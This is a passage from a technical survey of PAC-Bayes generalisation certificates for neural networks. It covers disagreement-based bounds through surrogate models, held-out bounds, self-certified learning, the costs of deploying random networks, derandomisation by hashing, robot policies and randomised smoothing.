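The inequality follows from dropping the subtracted term, because $f$ and $h$ must disagree whenever only one of them is right. Swapping $f$ and $h$ gives the same bound in the other direction, so the two error rates differ by at most the disagreement rate. If $h$ is the random network, the same argument works with the disagreement rate averaged over its draws.

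Nobody needs to know the right label to see whether two networks agree. One can run both on $m$ new unlabelled inputs and count the disagreements, $k$. If both networks are fixed and neither depends on these inputs, $k$ follows a binomial distribution. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true disagreement rate is at most

$$\bar p(k, m, \delta) = \max\Big\{p : \sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{m}{i} p^i (1-p)^{m-i} \ge \delta\Big\}.$$

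This is the highest rate at which $k$ or fewer disagreements would still have probability $\delta$. For example, 108 disagreements on 10,800 inputs give a limit of 1.25% at 99% confidence. If $h$ has a certificate of 2%, also at 99% confidence, the risk of $f$ is at most 3.25% with 98% confidence.

The inputs must be fresh, because two networks that agree on the training data may agree less elsewhere. In *Compression Based Bound for Non-Compressed Network*, Suzuki, Abe and Nishimura (2019) try to carry a bound from a compressed network back to the original without new data. A simple bound on the difference between the two networks depends on the complexity of the larger one, which compression was meant to avoid. They reduce this dependence with a refined form of Rademacher complexity, but their bound contains constants that nobody can compute. With fresh inputs, the complexity of $f$ does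 not enter the bound.

### Certificates from a random surrogate

In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) used disagreement to certify ordinary deterministic networks. They worked with a small convolutional network for MNIST and a standard 18-layer network, ResNet18, for CIFAR-10. They set aside 10% of the training images for validation and 20% of the rest (10,800 for MNIST and 9,000 for CIFAR-10) for counting disagreements.

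For each target they then trained a separate *surrogate* model with its own certificate. In the PAC-Bayes version, they first trained an ordinary network on part of the training data (20% for MNIST, 60% or 70% for CIFAR-10). They added Gaussian noise to its weights, then used the remaining examples both to train the resulting random network and to compute its certificate. The table shows averages over five runs, with all bounds at 99% confidence.

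| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random surrogate, test error | 0.82% | 11.33% |
| Random surrogate, certificate | 2.28% | 14.04% |
| Target, certificate | 4.83% | 28.13% |
| Target, test error | 0.50% | 5.84% |

These are valid, informative bounds for deep networks that nobody had modified or trained with a certificate in mind. The older bounds that Bazinet and colleagues could compute for the same networks were useless. One exceeded 100% by many orders of magnitude, and the other was 87% on MNIST and 91% on CIFAR-10, which is about the error rate of random guessing among ten classes. The new bounds are still about ten times the target network's test error on MNIST and five times on CIFAR-10.

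They are also about twice the surrogate's certificate on both datasets. If the target is right on every input, the surrogate disagrees with it exactly when the surrogate is wrong, so the disagreement rate equals the Gibbs risk. Each of the surrogate's mistakes then counts twice, once in its own certificate and once as a disagreement. A target with a low error rate comes close to this case.

More data cannot remove the double counting. If the deployed network $f$ has a lower error than its surrogate $Q$, they disagree at a rate of at least $R(Q) - R(f)$. The bound on $R(f)$ adds this rate to $R(Q)$, so it cannot fall below $2R(Q) - R(f)$, which is 16.8% with the CIFAR-10 test errors. Such a bound cannot show that the deployed network is better than its surrogate, even when it is much better.

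Noise on the weights adds disagreements. If 10% of draws give an input a different label from the target's, the input adds 0.1 to the count, even if the mean network and the vote both agree with the target. Bazinet and colleagues also had to estimate the average over draws by sampling, and they used only 2,000 draws on MNIST and 5,000 on CIFAR-10. They attribute the larger disagreement to both the sampling and the noise.

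A rough calculation suggests that corrections for limited sampling made up a larger share of the disagreement term on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. If the permitted failure probability is split equally between the four steps of the bound, a measured disagreement of 1% rises to 2.0% after the correction for 2,000 draws, then to 2.5% after the correction for 10,800 images. That is about what the disagreement term added to the MNIST certificate. With 150,000 draws, it would have added only about 1.5 points. On CIFAR-10, where the term added 14 points, the measured disagreement must have been around 11%, so most of the term came from disagreement between the networks.

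The target in these experiments came from a separate training run and is not the posterior mean. The disagreement therefore combines the effect of the noise with the differences between two training runs, and the published figures do not separate them. Someone who deployed the mean network could apply the same inequality to it. The bound would probably be tighter, since random and mean networks had similar error rates in earlier experiments with trained priors, although similar error rates do not guarantee agreement.

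### Fixed surrogates

The surrogate need not be random. Bazinet and colleagues also certified the same targets with several kinds of fixed network:

| Surrogate | Target certificate, MNIST | Target certificate, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on a random subset of the data | 1.79% | 17.36% |
| Compressed network | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| Trained by Pick-To-Learn | 3.90% | 57.13% |
| Random network (PAC-Bayes) | 4.83% | 28.13% |
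| Trained on a selected subset, best method | 21.50% | 81.72% |

Pick-To-Learn builds up a small training set from the data, and its certificate depends on how many examples it needs. The compressed network's certificate depends on how many bits are needed to describe the network. On MNIST, this certificate was 2.45%, slightly worse than the random network's 2.28%. But disagreement added only 1.0 point for the compressed network, compared with 2.55 for the random one, so the compressed network gave the better bound on the target.

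The best surrogate by far was also the simplest, a network trained on a random subset of the training data and tested on the rest. Its certificate is an ordinary test-set bound, with no complexity term. The method with the tightest bounds therefore used labelled held-out data to certify the surrogate and unlabelled data to extend that certificate to the target.

Unlabelled data work less well for the log loss. Two networks can assign quite different probabilities to the right label, and when those probabilities are small, a slight difference between them changes the loss a lot. To get useful bounds, Bazinet and colleagues had to use labels in the disagreement set too. With the random surrogate, the bound for the MNIST target was 0.26, while the target's test loss was 0.015.

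One can also train the surrogate to imitate the target on the unlabelled inputs. The surrogate then depends on those inputs, so its complexity enters the bound twice, once in its own certificate and once in the disagreement term. Bazinet and colleagues tried this with GPT-2, an early language model, trained to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews. With a loss that cannot exceed 0.18, the target's test loss was 0.010 and the bound was 0.152.

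### Certifying a change to a network

The inequality is also useful when neither network has a certificate. Engineers often *quantise* a network before deployment, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory and time. Bazinet and colleagues quantised two language models that classify Amazon reviews, GPT-2 and the smaller DistilBERT. Even the quantised models were too large for an informative certificate based on compression, but the difference in risk between each quantised model and its original was easy to bound.

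The bounds on disagreement were tightest with 8 bits per weight. Both models still reached bounds of about 2% with 4 bits, although GPT-2 needed extra training that accounted for the rounding. Performance dropped sharply with 2 bits. The disagreement set contained nearly three million reviews, so sampling error added almost nothing to these figures.

If a labelled test had shown that the original model's error rate was at most 6%, the 4-bit version's would be at most about 8%, with no more reviews to label. Fewer inputs can be enough. In a separate MNIST experiment, bounds from fewer than 1,000 inputs varied a lot from sample to sample, but using more than one or two thousand helped little.

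### Testing the deployed network directly

With labelled fresh data, one can skip the surrogate. The errors of a fixed network on a held-out set follow a binomial distribution, just as disagreements do, so the same formula gives an upper bound on its risk. For a network that makes 50 errors on 10,000 held-out examples, with $\delta = 0.01$,

$$\bar p(50,\ 10{,}000,\ 0.01) \approx 0.0069.$$

With 99% confidence, the network's error rate is at most 0.69%. This *held-out bound* requires only that the examples come from the distribution of interest and played no part in training or choosing the network. It needs no prior, no noise and no assumption about the architecture.

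The MNIST target made 50 errors on 10,000 test examples (0.50%), so its held-out bound would be 0.69%, compared with 4.83% through the random surrogate. For the CIFAR-10 target, the held-out bound would be about 6.4%, compared with 28.13% through the surrogate.

Fewer than a hundred labels can be enough to match the surrogate's result. If the MNIST target classified 93 labelled images without a mistake, the held-out bound would be 4.83%, and a network with an error rate of 0.5% would do this about 63% of the time. On CIFAR-10, 14 correct answers in a row would be enough. Anyone who can label a hundred images therefore has little reason to certify these two targets through a random network.

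### Using all the data twice

The usual objection to testing on held-out examples is that they could have been used to improve the network. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues argue for *self-certified learning*, in which a method uses all the available data both to train a predictor and to compute a reasonably tight certificate for it. PAC-Bayes bounds allow this because they hold for all posteriors at once.

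However, the tightest certificates rely on trained priors, which again require splitting the data. For MNIST, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained the posterior on all 60,000 training images but the prior on only 30,000 of them. They computed the certificate from the other 30,000 images, which are a held-out set for the prior network.

If the posterior equalled the prior, the certificate would be nearly the same as a held-out bound. Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021) give the exact difference in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* The *Chernoff bound*, a slightly looser alternative to the binomial bound, limits the binary KL divergence between the held-out error and the risk to $\ln(1/\delta)/n$. When the posterior equals the prior, the PAC-Bayes-kl bound is the same except that this limit is larger by $\ln(2\sqrt n)/n$.

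The convolutional MNIST network with the 1.55% certificate comes very close to this case. Its KL divergence divided by $n$ was 0.0001, or about 3 units in total with 30,000 examples. With $\delta = 0.025$, the numerator of the bound is

$$\underbrace{3}_{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)} + \underbrace{5.8}_{\ln(2\sqrt n)} + \underbrace{3.7}_{\ln(1/\delta)} = 12.5.$$

The KL divergence is the smallest of the three terms in the numerator and the only one that reflects learning after the prior. With the random network's reported training error of 1.27%, this numerator gives a certificate of about 1.6%. The published certificate is slightly lower, at 1.55%, which would fit the formula if the calculation had used $n = 60{,}000$. Without the KL divergence and the extra logarithm, the Chernoff bound for the same error would be 1.45%.

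One could instead test the prior network with no noise on its weights. Its test error was 1.04%, the same as the random network's. If its error rate on the 30,000 images were the same, the held-out bound would be about 1.15% at the same overall confidence as the certificate. This bound is tighter than the certificate and applies to a fixed, deployable network. The PAC-Bayes stage also trained on the second half of the data, but this did not improve accuracy on this task.

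On CIFAR-10, a nine-layer prior network trained on half the data had a test error of 25.2%. Training with the objective $f_{\text{lambda}}$ gave a random network with an error of 23.1%, but the posterior moved far enough from the prior to raise the certificate to 37.3%. With $f_{\text{classic}}$, the posterior stayed closer to the prior, and the random network had an error of 25.4% and a certificate of 29.0%. A held-out bound on the prior network, using the same 25,000 images as these certificates, would be about 25.7%. Training on those images as well could therefore improve the predictor, but the improved predictor had a weaker guarantee than the prior network would have had.

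A different kind of classifier shows the same pattern. *Self-Certifying Classification by Linearized Deep Assignment* (Boll, Zeilmann and colleagues, 2023) uses a ResNet18 to extract features and puts noise only on the starting state of the last stage. The prior was trained on one part of the data, and the posterior was fine-tuned and certified on the other. On CIFAR-10, the prior had a test error of 5.49%. The posterior had a test error of 5.31% and a certificate of 6.36% at 99% confidence. With 15,000 certification images, the number used in another of the paper's comparisons, a held-out bound for an error of 5.49% would be about 5.9%.

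An untrained prior would avoid splitting the data, but the MNIST certificates with untrained priors were above 20%.

### When data are scarce

The case for self-certification is stronger with small datasets, where holding out examples can seriously harm training. Foong and colleagues tested this on artificial two-class problems with one input variable and as few as 30 examples. To find out how tight each type of bound could be in principle, they used 80,000 practice problems to optimise a learning method for each. For PAC-Bayes, this included optimising the prior and, in some versions, the form of the bound.

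The best PAC-Bayes bounds were slightly tighter than any Chernoff held-out bound, but the binomial held-out bound was tighter still. The binomial bound was tightest with 40% of the examples used for training and 60% for testing. Foong and colleagues also prove that when the posterior equals the prior, the standard PAC-Bayes argument can at best reduce to the Chernoff bound, not the binomial one. This puts PAC-Bayes at a disadvantage that matters when $n$ is small.

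The classifier with the held-out bound had the tighter guarantee but predicted less accurately. At the 40% split, its true risk was roughly double that of the PAC-Bayes classifier. With 30 examples, it had trained on only 12, while the PAC-Bayes posterior had used all 30.

Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021), in *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They compared self-certified random networks with ordinary networks tested on held-out data, using four real datasets of 3,751 to 11,183 examples. To imitate scarcity, they randomly deleted up to 98% of the data. With at least 75% removed, the PAC-Bayes certificates were clearly tighter than both the Chernoff and binomial held-out bounds. On the two smallest datasets, Spambase and Bioresponse, the held-out bounds rose to between 70% and 80%, while the certificates stayed below 20% on Spambase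 and below 50% on Bioresponse.

*Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks* attributes its conflict with Foong and colleagues to the use of real data and a different way of training. How the data was split probably matters at least as much. The ordinary networks always had 10% of the data held out, while the self-certified networks could have 20% to 50% left for the certificate, whichever gave the best result. With 98% of Spambase removed, 92 examples remained, so the held-out set had about nine. Even if a network got all nine right, the binomial bound on its error rate would be 31% at the paper's confidence level. With half the data held out, a perfect score would give a bound of 7%. The paper acknowledges that the results may depend on the held-out share and reports similar results with 20%, but that is still only 18 examples.

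These experiments show that PAC-Bayes can give a better guarantee than a small held-out set, but not that it beats the best split between training and held-out data. They also don't certify the deployed mean network, because a self-certified guarantee applies to the random network. If all the data went into training, none remain to test the mean network or to count how often it disagrees with the random one. *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks* found no large difference between the two networks' test errors, but it needed held-out data to measure them.

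### Reused test sets and repeated selection

A held-out bound is no longer valid if the held-out results influence the choice of network. Suppose a team tests 1,000 networks on the same 10,000 examples and deploys the best, which makes 50 errors. If the team fixed the list of candidates in advance, it can correct for the selection by dividing $\delta$ by 1,000, which raises the bound from 0.69% to 0.87%. For a million candidates, the bound would be about 1.0%. The correction is small, but it requires an accurate count of the candidates, and nobody knows that count for a public benchmark that many groups have used for years to decide what to try next.

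PAC-Bayes has an advantage here because one may compare any number of posteriors on the certificate's data without adding a correction to the bound. Choices that affect the prior, such as its noise level or the dropout rate used to train it, do require a correction. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues point out that even 42 million combinations of settings would add only $\ln(42{,}000{,}000)/30{,}000 \approx 0.0006$ to the right-hand side of the bound. For the convolutional MNIST network, that would raise the certificate from about 1.6% to 1.8%. A held-out set used for selection needs a similar logarithmic correction, so the advantage is modest. A team with enough labels can avoid the correction by keeping one set back until it has chosen the final network, and then using it once.

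When labels are too scarce or expensive for that but unlabelled inputs are plentiful, disagreement bounds are a good option, particularly for a network that changes often. Each quantised or retrained version needs only one or two thousand fresh inputs to get a guarantee from a certified surrogate. Comparing each version with the original surrogate rather than its immediate predecessor keeps the losses from adding up.

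## What would it take to deploy the random network itself?

One could deploy the random network that the certificate already covers, instead of finding a guarantee for a fixed network. The certificate would then apply without derandomisation, as long as new inputs came from the same source as the training data.

Current hardware can run the random network, but it needs up to twice the memory of a fixed one, and drawing the weights can take much longer than the prediction itself. A bigger obstacle is that the same input can get different labels on different runs. The usual remedies for the overhead and the inconsistent labels change when or how the network draws its weights, and some invalidate the certificate.

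### When to draw the weights

Suppose the posterior puts 99% of its probability on a perfect network and 1% on a network that is always wrong. The Gibbs risk is 1%. If the random network draws fresh weights for every input, it makes about 100 scattered mistakes in 10,000 inputs. A frozen draw makes either no mistakes or 10,000. One could also draw new weights for each session or each device:

| New weights for each | Expected errors in 10,000 inputs | Standard deviation | Chance of no errors |
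|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 100 | 10 | practically 0 |
| Session of 100 inputs | 100 | 99 | 37% |
| Device handling 1,000 inputs | 100 | 315 | 90% |
| Deployment (frozen draw) | 100 | 995 | 99% |

The certificate bounds only the expected number of errors, which is the same in every row as long as the draws do not depend on the inputs.

The other columns can matter a lot to users. With fresh draws, running an input twice is a useful check because both runs fail on only one input in 10,000, but with a frozen draw the second run repeats any mistake the first one made. A manufacturer that froze one draw in each of 1,000 devices would ship about ten that never work, though their owners would notice this sooner than scattered errors.

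Networks drawn from a real posterior can vary much less in error than this. Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2021) drew 400 networks from a posterior trained on MNIST. The networks' test errors averaged 0.77%, with a standard deviation of only 0.02 percentage points. In a similar experiment with ten times the noise variance, the average was 1.20% and the standard deviation 0.08 points. Almost any frozen draw from these posteriors would have performed close to the average. But the ordinary certificate cannot rule out a small share of very bad networks.

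### Guarantees for a frozen draw

Markov's inequality turns a limit on the average into a limit on a single draw. For any threshold $t$,

$$\Pr_{w \sim Q}[R(w) \ge t] \le \frac{R(Q)}{t}.$$

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues obtained a certificate of 1.55% on MNIST. If it holds, at most 10% of draws have a risk of 15.5% or more, and at most 5% have a risk of 31% or more. At 99% confidence, the limit on a draw's risk would be 155%, which is vacuous. For the T-600 network, whose certificate is 16.1%, the limit is already vacuous at 90% confidence. The Gibbs risk alone cannot give a tighter bound in general, because the posterior with the always-wrong network meets the inequality exactly at $t = 1$.

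A *disintegrated* PAC-Bayes bound does much better by using more information about the network drawn. Blanchard and Fleuret, and Catoni, introduced such bounds in 2007. The simplest version has a short proof:

1. For networks drawn from the prior, the quantity $e^{\,n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R(w)\|R(w))}$ is at most $2\sqrt n$ on average over training sets and draws. This is also the starting point for the ordinary PAC-Bayes-kl bound.
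2. If the networks come from the posterior instead, multiplying the quantity by $p(w)/q(w)$ corrects for the change, so the average is still at most $2\sqrt n$.
3. By Markov's inequality, the corrected quantity is at most $2\sqrt n/\delta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training set and the draw.

Taking logarithms gives

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R(w)\,\|\,R(w)\big) \le \frac{\ln\frac{q(w)}{p(w)} + \ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{n}.$$

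This bound has the same form as the ordinary one, but it uses the training error and log ratio of the single network drawn. The KL divergence in the ordinary bound is the average of this log ratio. Both approaches use Markov's inequality, but here it is applied to an exponential, so making the allowed failure probability ten times smaller adds only 2.3 to the numerator. Applying it directly to the risk would make the limit ten times larger.

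For the MNIST network with the 1.55% certificate, the KL divergence was about 3 and the training error was 1.27%. If a frozen draw had the same values, the disintegrated bound would limit its risk to about 1.7% with 99.9% confidence. Markov's inequality limits a frozen draw's risk to 31% with about 91% confidence, after allowing for the certificate's chance of failure.

Developers could also often detect a bad draw before deployment. If the always-wrong network is wrong on the training data too, its bound is 100%, and they can discard it. To keep the guarantee valid, they must divide $\delta$ by the number of draws they allow themselves, but for 20 draws this adds only 3 to the numerator.

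The bound has two restrictions that the ordinary one lacks. It covers only the posterior from a training method fixed in advance, not all posteriors at once. Leblanc and Germain point out that it also covers only a network drawn at random, not one that somebody chooses. It therefore gives no guarantee for the mean network.

Viallard and colleagues compared bounds for a single frozen draw with ordinary bounds for the random network. Their frozen-draw bound uses the Rényi divergence instead of the log ratio, which depends on the noise in the particular draw and made training unstable. For Gaussians with equal spread, this divergence is twice the KL divergence. In the MNIST experiment with an average test error of 0.77%, the frozen-draw bound was 1.31% and the ordinary bound was 3.63%.

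The guarantee for a single network is tighter than the one for the average, which seems odd. Viallard and colleagues attribute this to sampling, because they estimated the random network's training error from only 400 draws. A rough calculation supports them. At 95% confidence, the correction for 400 draws raises a training error of 0.92% to about 3.1%. With the 150,000 draws that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used, the guarantee for the average would also have been about 1.3%. So freezing the draw did not really tighten the guarantee, but it barely loosened it either, and it avoided the sampling.

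### The cost of fresh weights for every input

A Gaussian posterior has a mean and a standard deviation for every weight, which doubles the number of stored parameters. The largest CIFAR-10 network that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained has 13 million weights, so its random version needs 26 million parameters. At four bytes per parameter, that takes about 104 megabytes instead of 52. If all weights have the same noise level, as in the experiments by Viallard and colleagues, one extra number is enough.

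For each image, the network must generate 13 million Gaussian random numbers, multiply each by a standard deviation and add a mean. In a fully connected layer, each weight is used in only one multiplication per image, so drawing a weight takes more computation than using it. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at many positions in the image, so drawing them is a smaller share of the total computation.

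Drawing fresh weights for every image also makes it harder to process images in batches. A fixed network can load its weights from memory once and use them for a hundred images, but the random network needs a separate set of weights for each image.

*Accelerated Execution of Bayesian Neural Networks using a Single Probabilistic Forward Pass* (Klein, Selker and colleagues, 2025) reports running times on small ARM processors, the type found in phones and single-board computers. Each prediction used 30 sampled networks to estimate uncertainty. The random network needs only one, so it takes about a thirtieth as long. The table shows the times in seconds for ResNet-18 on a Cortex-A72 processor. The last column is for a method that replaces sampling with calculations on means and variances.

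| Images in batch | Fixed network | One sampled network | Means and variances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.035 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.40 | 6.96 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 5.2 | 69 |

For a single image, the sampled network takes 28 times as long as the fixed one. For 100 images that share one draw, it takes only 1.5 times as long. These figures are consistent with each draw taking slightly under a second and each image adding about 0.04 seconds. At that rate, 100 images with separate draws would take about 97 seconds.

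These figures probably overstate the time needed to draw weights. Klein and colleagues used a compiler to optimise the fixed network for the processor, but ran the sampled networks in Pyro, a general-purpose research library. Even their smallest network took 20 milliseconds per sampled pass, compared with 0.1 for the optimised fixed version, and much of that time is probably software overhead. Specialised hardware could reduce the time further. Klein and colleagues describe accelerators with large numbers of built-in Gaussian random-number generators, and early experiments that use the natural noise of optical components or resistive memory. With physical noise, the certificate would have to use the distribution the hardware actually produces.

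The random network needs only one pass per prediction. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used 100 networks for each vote, so a vote with fresh draws takes about 100 times as much computation. Storing 100 draws and reusing them would avoid generating new random numbers for each prediction, but it would take about 5 gigabytes for the 13-million-weight network, and the factor-of-two bound may not hold for the stored set.

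Calculating the certificate also takes a lot of compute, but it happens only once and doesn't slow the deployed network. With 150,000 draws and 30,000 certification images, it takes 4.5 billion image passes, though the same draw can be used for all 30,000 images.

### Which shortcuts keep the certificate valid?

The certificate still holds if all the images in a batch share one draw of the weights. Each image is still classified with weights drawn from the posterior, so the expected error rate is unchanged, although errors within a batch may now occur together.

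Another valid shortcut is to draw the activations instead of the weights. Each unit in a fully connected layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs $x_j$. If the weights are independent Gaussians with means $\mu_j$ and standard deviations $\sigma_j$, the sum is also Gaussian, with

$$\text{mean} = \sum_j \mu_j x_j, \qquad \text{variance} = \sum_j \sigma_j^2 x_j^2.$$

The network can therefore draw each unit's weighted sum directly, apply the nonlinearity and pass the result to the next layer. A layer with 600 inputs and 600 units then needs 600 random numbers instead of 360,000. Two ordinary matrix multiplications give the means and variances, and they work in batches even though every input gets its own noise. For each input, the output has exactly the same distribution as with freshly drawn weights, so the certificate still applies.

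This is not exact for convolutional layers. The sums at different positions in the image use the same random weights, so they are correlated. Drawing each sum independently gives a different random predictor, which the certificate does not cover.

The *probabilistic forward pass* that Klein and colleagues use removes sampling altogether. It passes a mean and a variance for every activation through the network, using the formulas above with extra terms for uncertain inputs. The output of each ReLU unit is not Gaussian, so the method replaces its distribution with a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance. It also treats activations as independent.

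These approximations change the predictor, and Klein and colleagues changed the posterior too. They multiplied all the variances by a factor chosen to improve the detection of unfamiliar images, then trained some networks further. The rescaling left accuracy at 91.5% on CIFAR-10 but lowered it from 81.5% to 62.7% on CINIC-10, a harder dataset, where further training raised it only to 63.9%. A certificate for the original random network would not have covered the altered one.

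The probabilistic forward pass was 38 times faster than running 30 sampled networks on one image, but this saving is mostly irrelevant to deploying the random network, which needs only one sample. For a single image on the Cortex-A72, the probabilistic pass took 0.76 seconds, compared with 0.97 for one sampled network. For 100 images that all used the same sampled network, the probabilistic pass was 13 times slower than sampling.

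Restricting the noise to the last layer saves much more time. In experiments by Klein and colleagues, it cut an optimised probabilistic forward pass from 1,025 to 36 milliseconds. With sampling, networks with noise only in the last layer were about one percentage point more accurate than fully random ones on both datasets. Removing noise from the other layers changes the posterior, so the network needs a new certificate. But there is then little reason to deploy the random version, since the factor-of-two bound for linear classifiers also covers the mean network.

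### Getting the same answer twice

On MNIST, the noise can reduce accuracy by several percentage points with an untrained prior, but hardly at all with a trained one. Even an accurate random network sometimes gives the same input different labels on different runs. Two runs can disagree only if at least one is wrong, so the average disagreement rate is at most twice the network's average error rate. If the certificate bounds that error rate at 1.55%, up to 3.1% of inputs could get a different label on a second run.

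In Leblanc and Germain's breast cancer example, that would mean up to 31 changed diagnoses if a hospital ran the same 1,000 patients' scans through the network again. The hospital could draw weights once per patient and save the diagnosis. This would leave the expected error rate unchanged, but a second hospital could still reach a different diagnosis from the same scan, and two patients with identical scans could get different results by chance. Leblanc and Germain add that randomness can make it harder to see how a model reached its prediction, which matters when checking it for fairness.

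Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta (2019), in *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic*, list more practical objections. Random classifiers are hard to debug and test, and users can exploit them. If a spam filter catches a particular email 99% of the time, independently on each attempt, a spammer who sends 100 copies has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. The certificate applies only when each input gets a single try, so it does not cover this case, or that of a doctor who reruns a scan until the network gives the expected answer.

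Cotter and colleagues study a remedy called *hashing*. A hash function turns the input into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. This number could be the seed for drawing a neural network's weights. The network would then always give the same input the same label, while different inputs would still get different weights.

Hashing produces a deterministic classifier whose error rate is close to the Gibbs risk if no single input is too common. Cotter and colleagues prove this for two-class classifiers. Suppose there are 10,000 equally common inputs, and the random classifier mislabels each with probability 1%. With 95% confidence over the choice of hash function, the deterministic classifier's error rate is within about 0.45 percentage points of the random classifier's. With a million inputs, the difference is at most about 0.045 points.

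Common inputs make it hard for any deterministic classifier to match a random one. If one input makes up a fifth of all traffic and the random classifier gives it each label half the time, then for some measure of performance, every deterministic classifier differs from the random one by at least 10 percentage points. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (2026) gives a similar result for its own randomised predictors, under assumptions that spread the inputs out. These assumptions cover, for example, Gaussian inputs and uniformly random binary inputs with enough features. In the binary case, seventeen features are enough to keep the added error below one percentage point with 95% confidence.

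Hashing does not make the network faster, since each input still needs its own weights. It also gives similar inputs unrelated weights. A spammer can add a space to an email and get a new draw of the weights, and two almost identical scans can get different diagnoses. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) looks for methods that avoid this, because fairness often requires treating similar people similarly.

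Cotter and colleagues suggest sorting inputs into groups of similar cases and hashing the group instead of the input, so that all inputs in a group share the same random number. Fewer groups make the classifier more consistent, but its error rate may be further from the Gibbs risk. With one group, the network uses the same frozen draw of weights for every input.

### Robot policies

Random predictors are easier to accept in robotics, where a robot can keep the same weights for a whole task. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) applies PAC-Bayes bounds to policies, the rules that turn a robot's sensor readings into actions. Each training example is an entire environment, such as an obstacle course or an object to grasp. A policy's loss is a cost between 0 and 1 for the whole run. The bound limits the expected cost in a new environment when the robot draws its policy from the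 posterior.

To match this guarantee, the robot should draw a policy before each run and keep it until the end. Drawing a new one at every step could be dangerous. If one policy passes obstacles on the left and another on the right, both may always succeed, but a robot that keeps switching between them could drive straight into an obstacle. Drawing once per run also adds very little computation.

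Using 1,000 simulated environments, Majumdar and colleagues guaranteed that a ground vehicle would avoid collisions in at least 87.9% of new environments on average. With 2,000 training objects, they guaranteed a grasping success rate of 70.6% for a robot arm controlled by a neural network. A small drone with a guaranteed success rate of 88.6% succeeded in 18 of 20 trials on real obstacle courses. This agrees with the guarantee but is weak evidence for it, because it only shows, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is above about 72%. The guarantee also assumes that the real courses resemble the simulated ones.

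If each drone instead kept one policy permanently, the guarantee would be much weaker. The average failure rate is at most 11.4%, so by Markov's inequality up to 23% of drones could fail in at least half of all environments.

Later work extends the approach to other tasks. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025) computes certificates for simulated walking and running robots during training. In one task, the bounds became informative within 100,000 training steps and mostly tightened as the policy improved. *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026), a review, reports growing use of PAC-Bayes bounds in robot learning, both to certify and to train policies.

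### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing protects a classifier against small, deliberate changes to its inputs. It adds noise to the input and leaves the weights alone. Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues (2024), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks*, describe the standard method, which comes from Cohen and others in 2019. Given a base network $h$, the smoothed classifier returns the label that $h$ gives most often to noisy copies of the input:

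$$g(x) = \arg\max_y \Pr[h(x + \varepsilon) = y],$$

where $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every component. If the winning label has a probability of at least $p > 1/2$, no change to the input shorter than

$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, the radius $r$ is 0.64.

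This guarantee does not cover the base network. Suppose the base network classifies an image as a bird but almost everything around it as a cat. The noisy copies nearly always land in the surrounding region, so the smoothed classifier outputs "cat" with a large guaranteed radius. The base network still outputs "bird", and a tiny change to the image can flip that output. Benefiting from the guarantee requires deploying the smoothed classifier.

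Deploying the random network requires many passes for each input. Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a deep network, so one runs noisy copies of the input through it and computes a lower confidence limit on $p$. Even if all 100 copies get the same label, the limit at 99.9% confidence is only 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.75 when $\sigma = 0.5$. With 1,000 unanimous copies, the radius is 1.23. Unlike fresh weights, though, noisy inputs are easy to process in batches, because all the copies go through the same network.

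The smoothed classifier is deterministic in theory, but estimates of it from random copies can differ when two labels are nearly tied. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) fixes the noise in advance, so a given input always gets the same label. With enough noise samples, the resulting classifier provably performs about as well as the randomised original.

Smoothing guarantees that an answer is stable but not that it is correct. Mustafa and colleagues combine it with a PAC-Bayes bound to get an upper limit on how often a classifier errs on new inputs, even when an attacker can alter each input by a limited amount. Their predictor draws weights from a posterior and then smooths the resulting network with noisy copies of the input. They obtained the first informative bounds of this kind for random convolutional networks, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. To use such a bound as it stands, one would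 have to run the predictor with both the random weights and the input noise.

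## Does the certificate explain why the ordinary network generalises?

The certificate only partly explains the ordinary network's success. If the prior is untrained, the certificate is evidence that the network lies in a large region of weights that do well on average. That is a plausible reason for the network's own low error, but nobody has proved the connection, and the same certificate would also hold for a much worse network.

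A guarantee can be tight without explaining why a network generalises. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan, 2021) distinguishes a bound's explanatory power from its predictive power, using the held-out bound as the example. That bound is as tight as a bound can be, but it explains the network's success on new data only by its success on other new data. It does not explain how training found such a network without seeing those data. Nagarajan therefore suggests that an explanation should use no more information than the learner had, though the thesis later questions this rule.

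By this standard, the tightest certificates explain the least. The MNIST certificate of 1.55% was close to a held-out bound on a prior network that was already accurate. The T-600 certificate of 16.1% is far looser, but its prior was centred on random initial weights, so certificates of this kind are more likely to explain generalisation, if any here do.

### The flat-region explanation

Dziugaite and Roy's working hypothesis was that stochastic gradient descent finds a good network only if a relatively large volume of nearly equally good networks surrounds it. The idea goes back to the 1990s, when Hinton and van Camp, and Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, linked it to description length. If small changes to the weights barely worsen the network's performance, each weight can be written with only a few digits, which leaves less room for memorised examples.

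PAC-Bayes makes "large" precise. Take a region $A$ of weight space with prior probability $P(A)$, and let the posterior be the prior restricted to $A$. Inside the region $q(w) = p(w)/P(A)$, so

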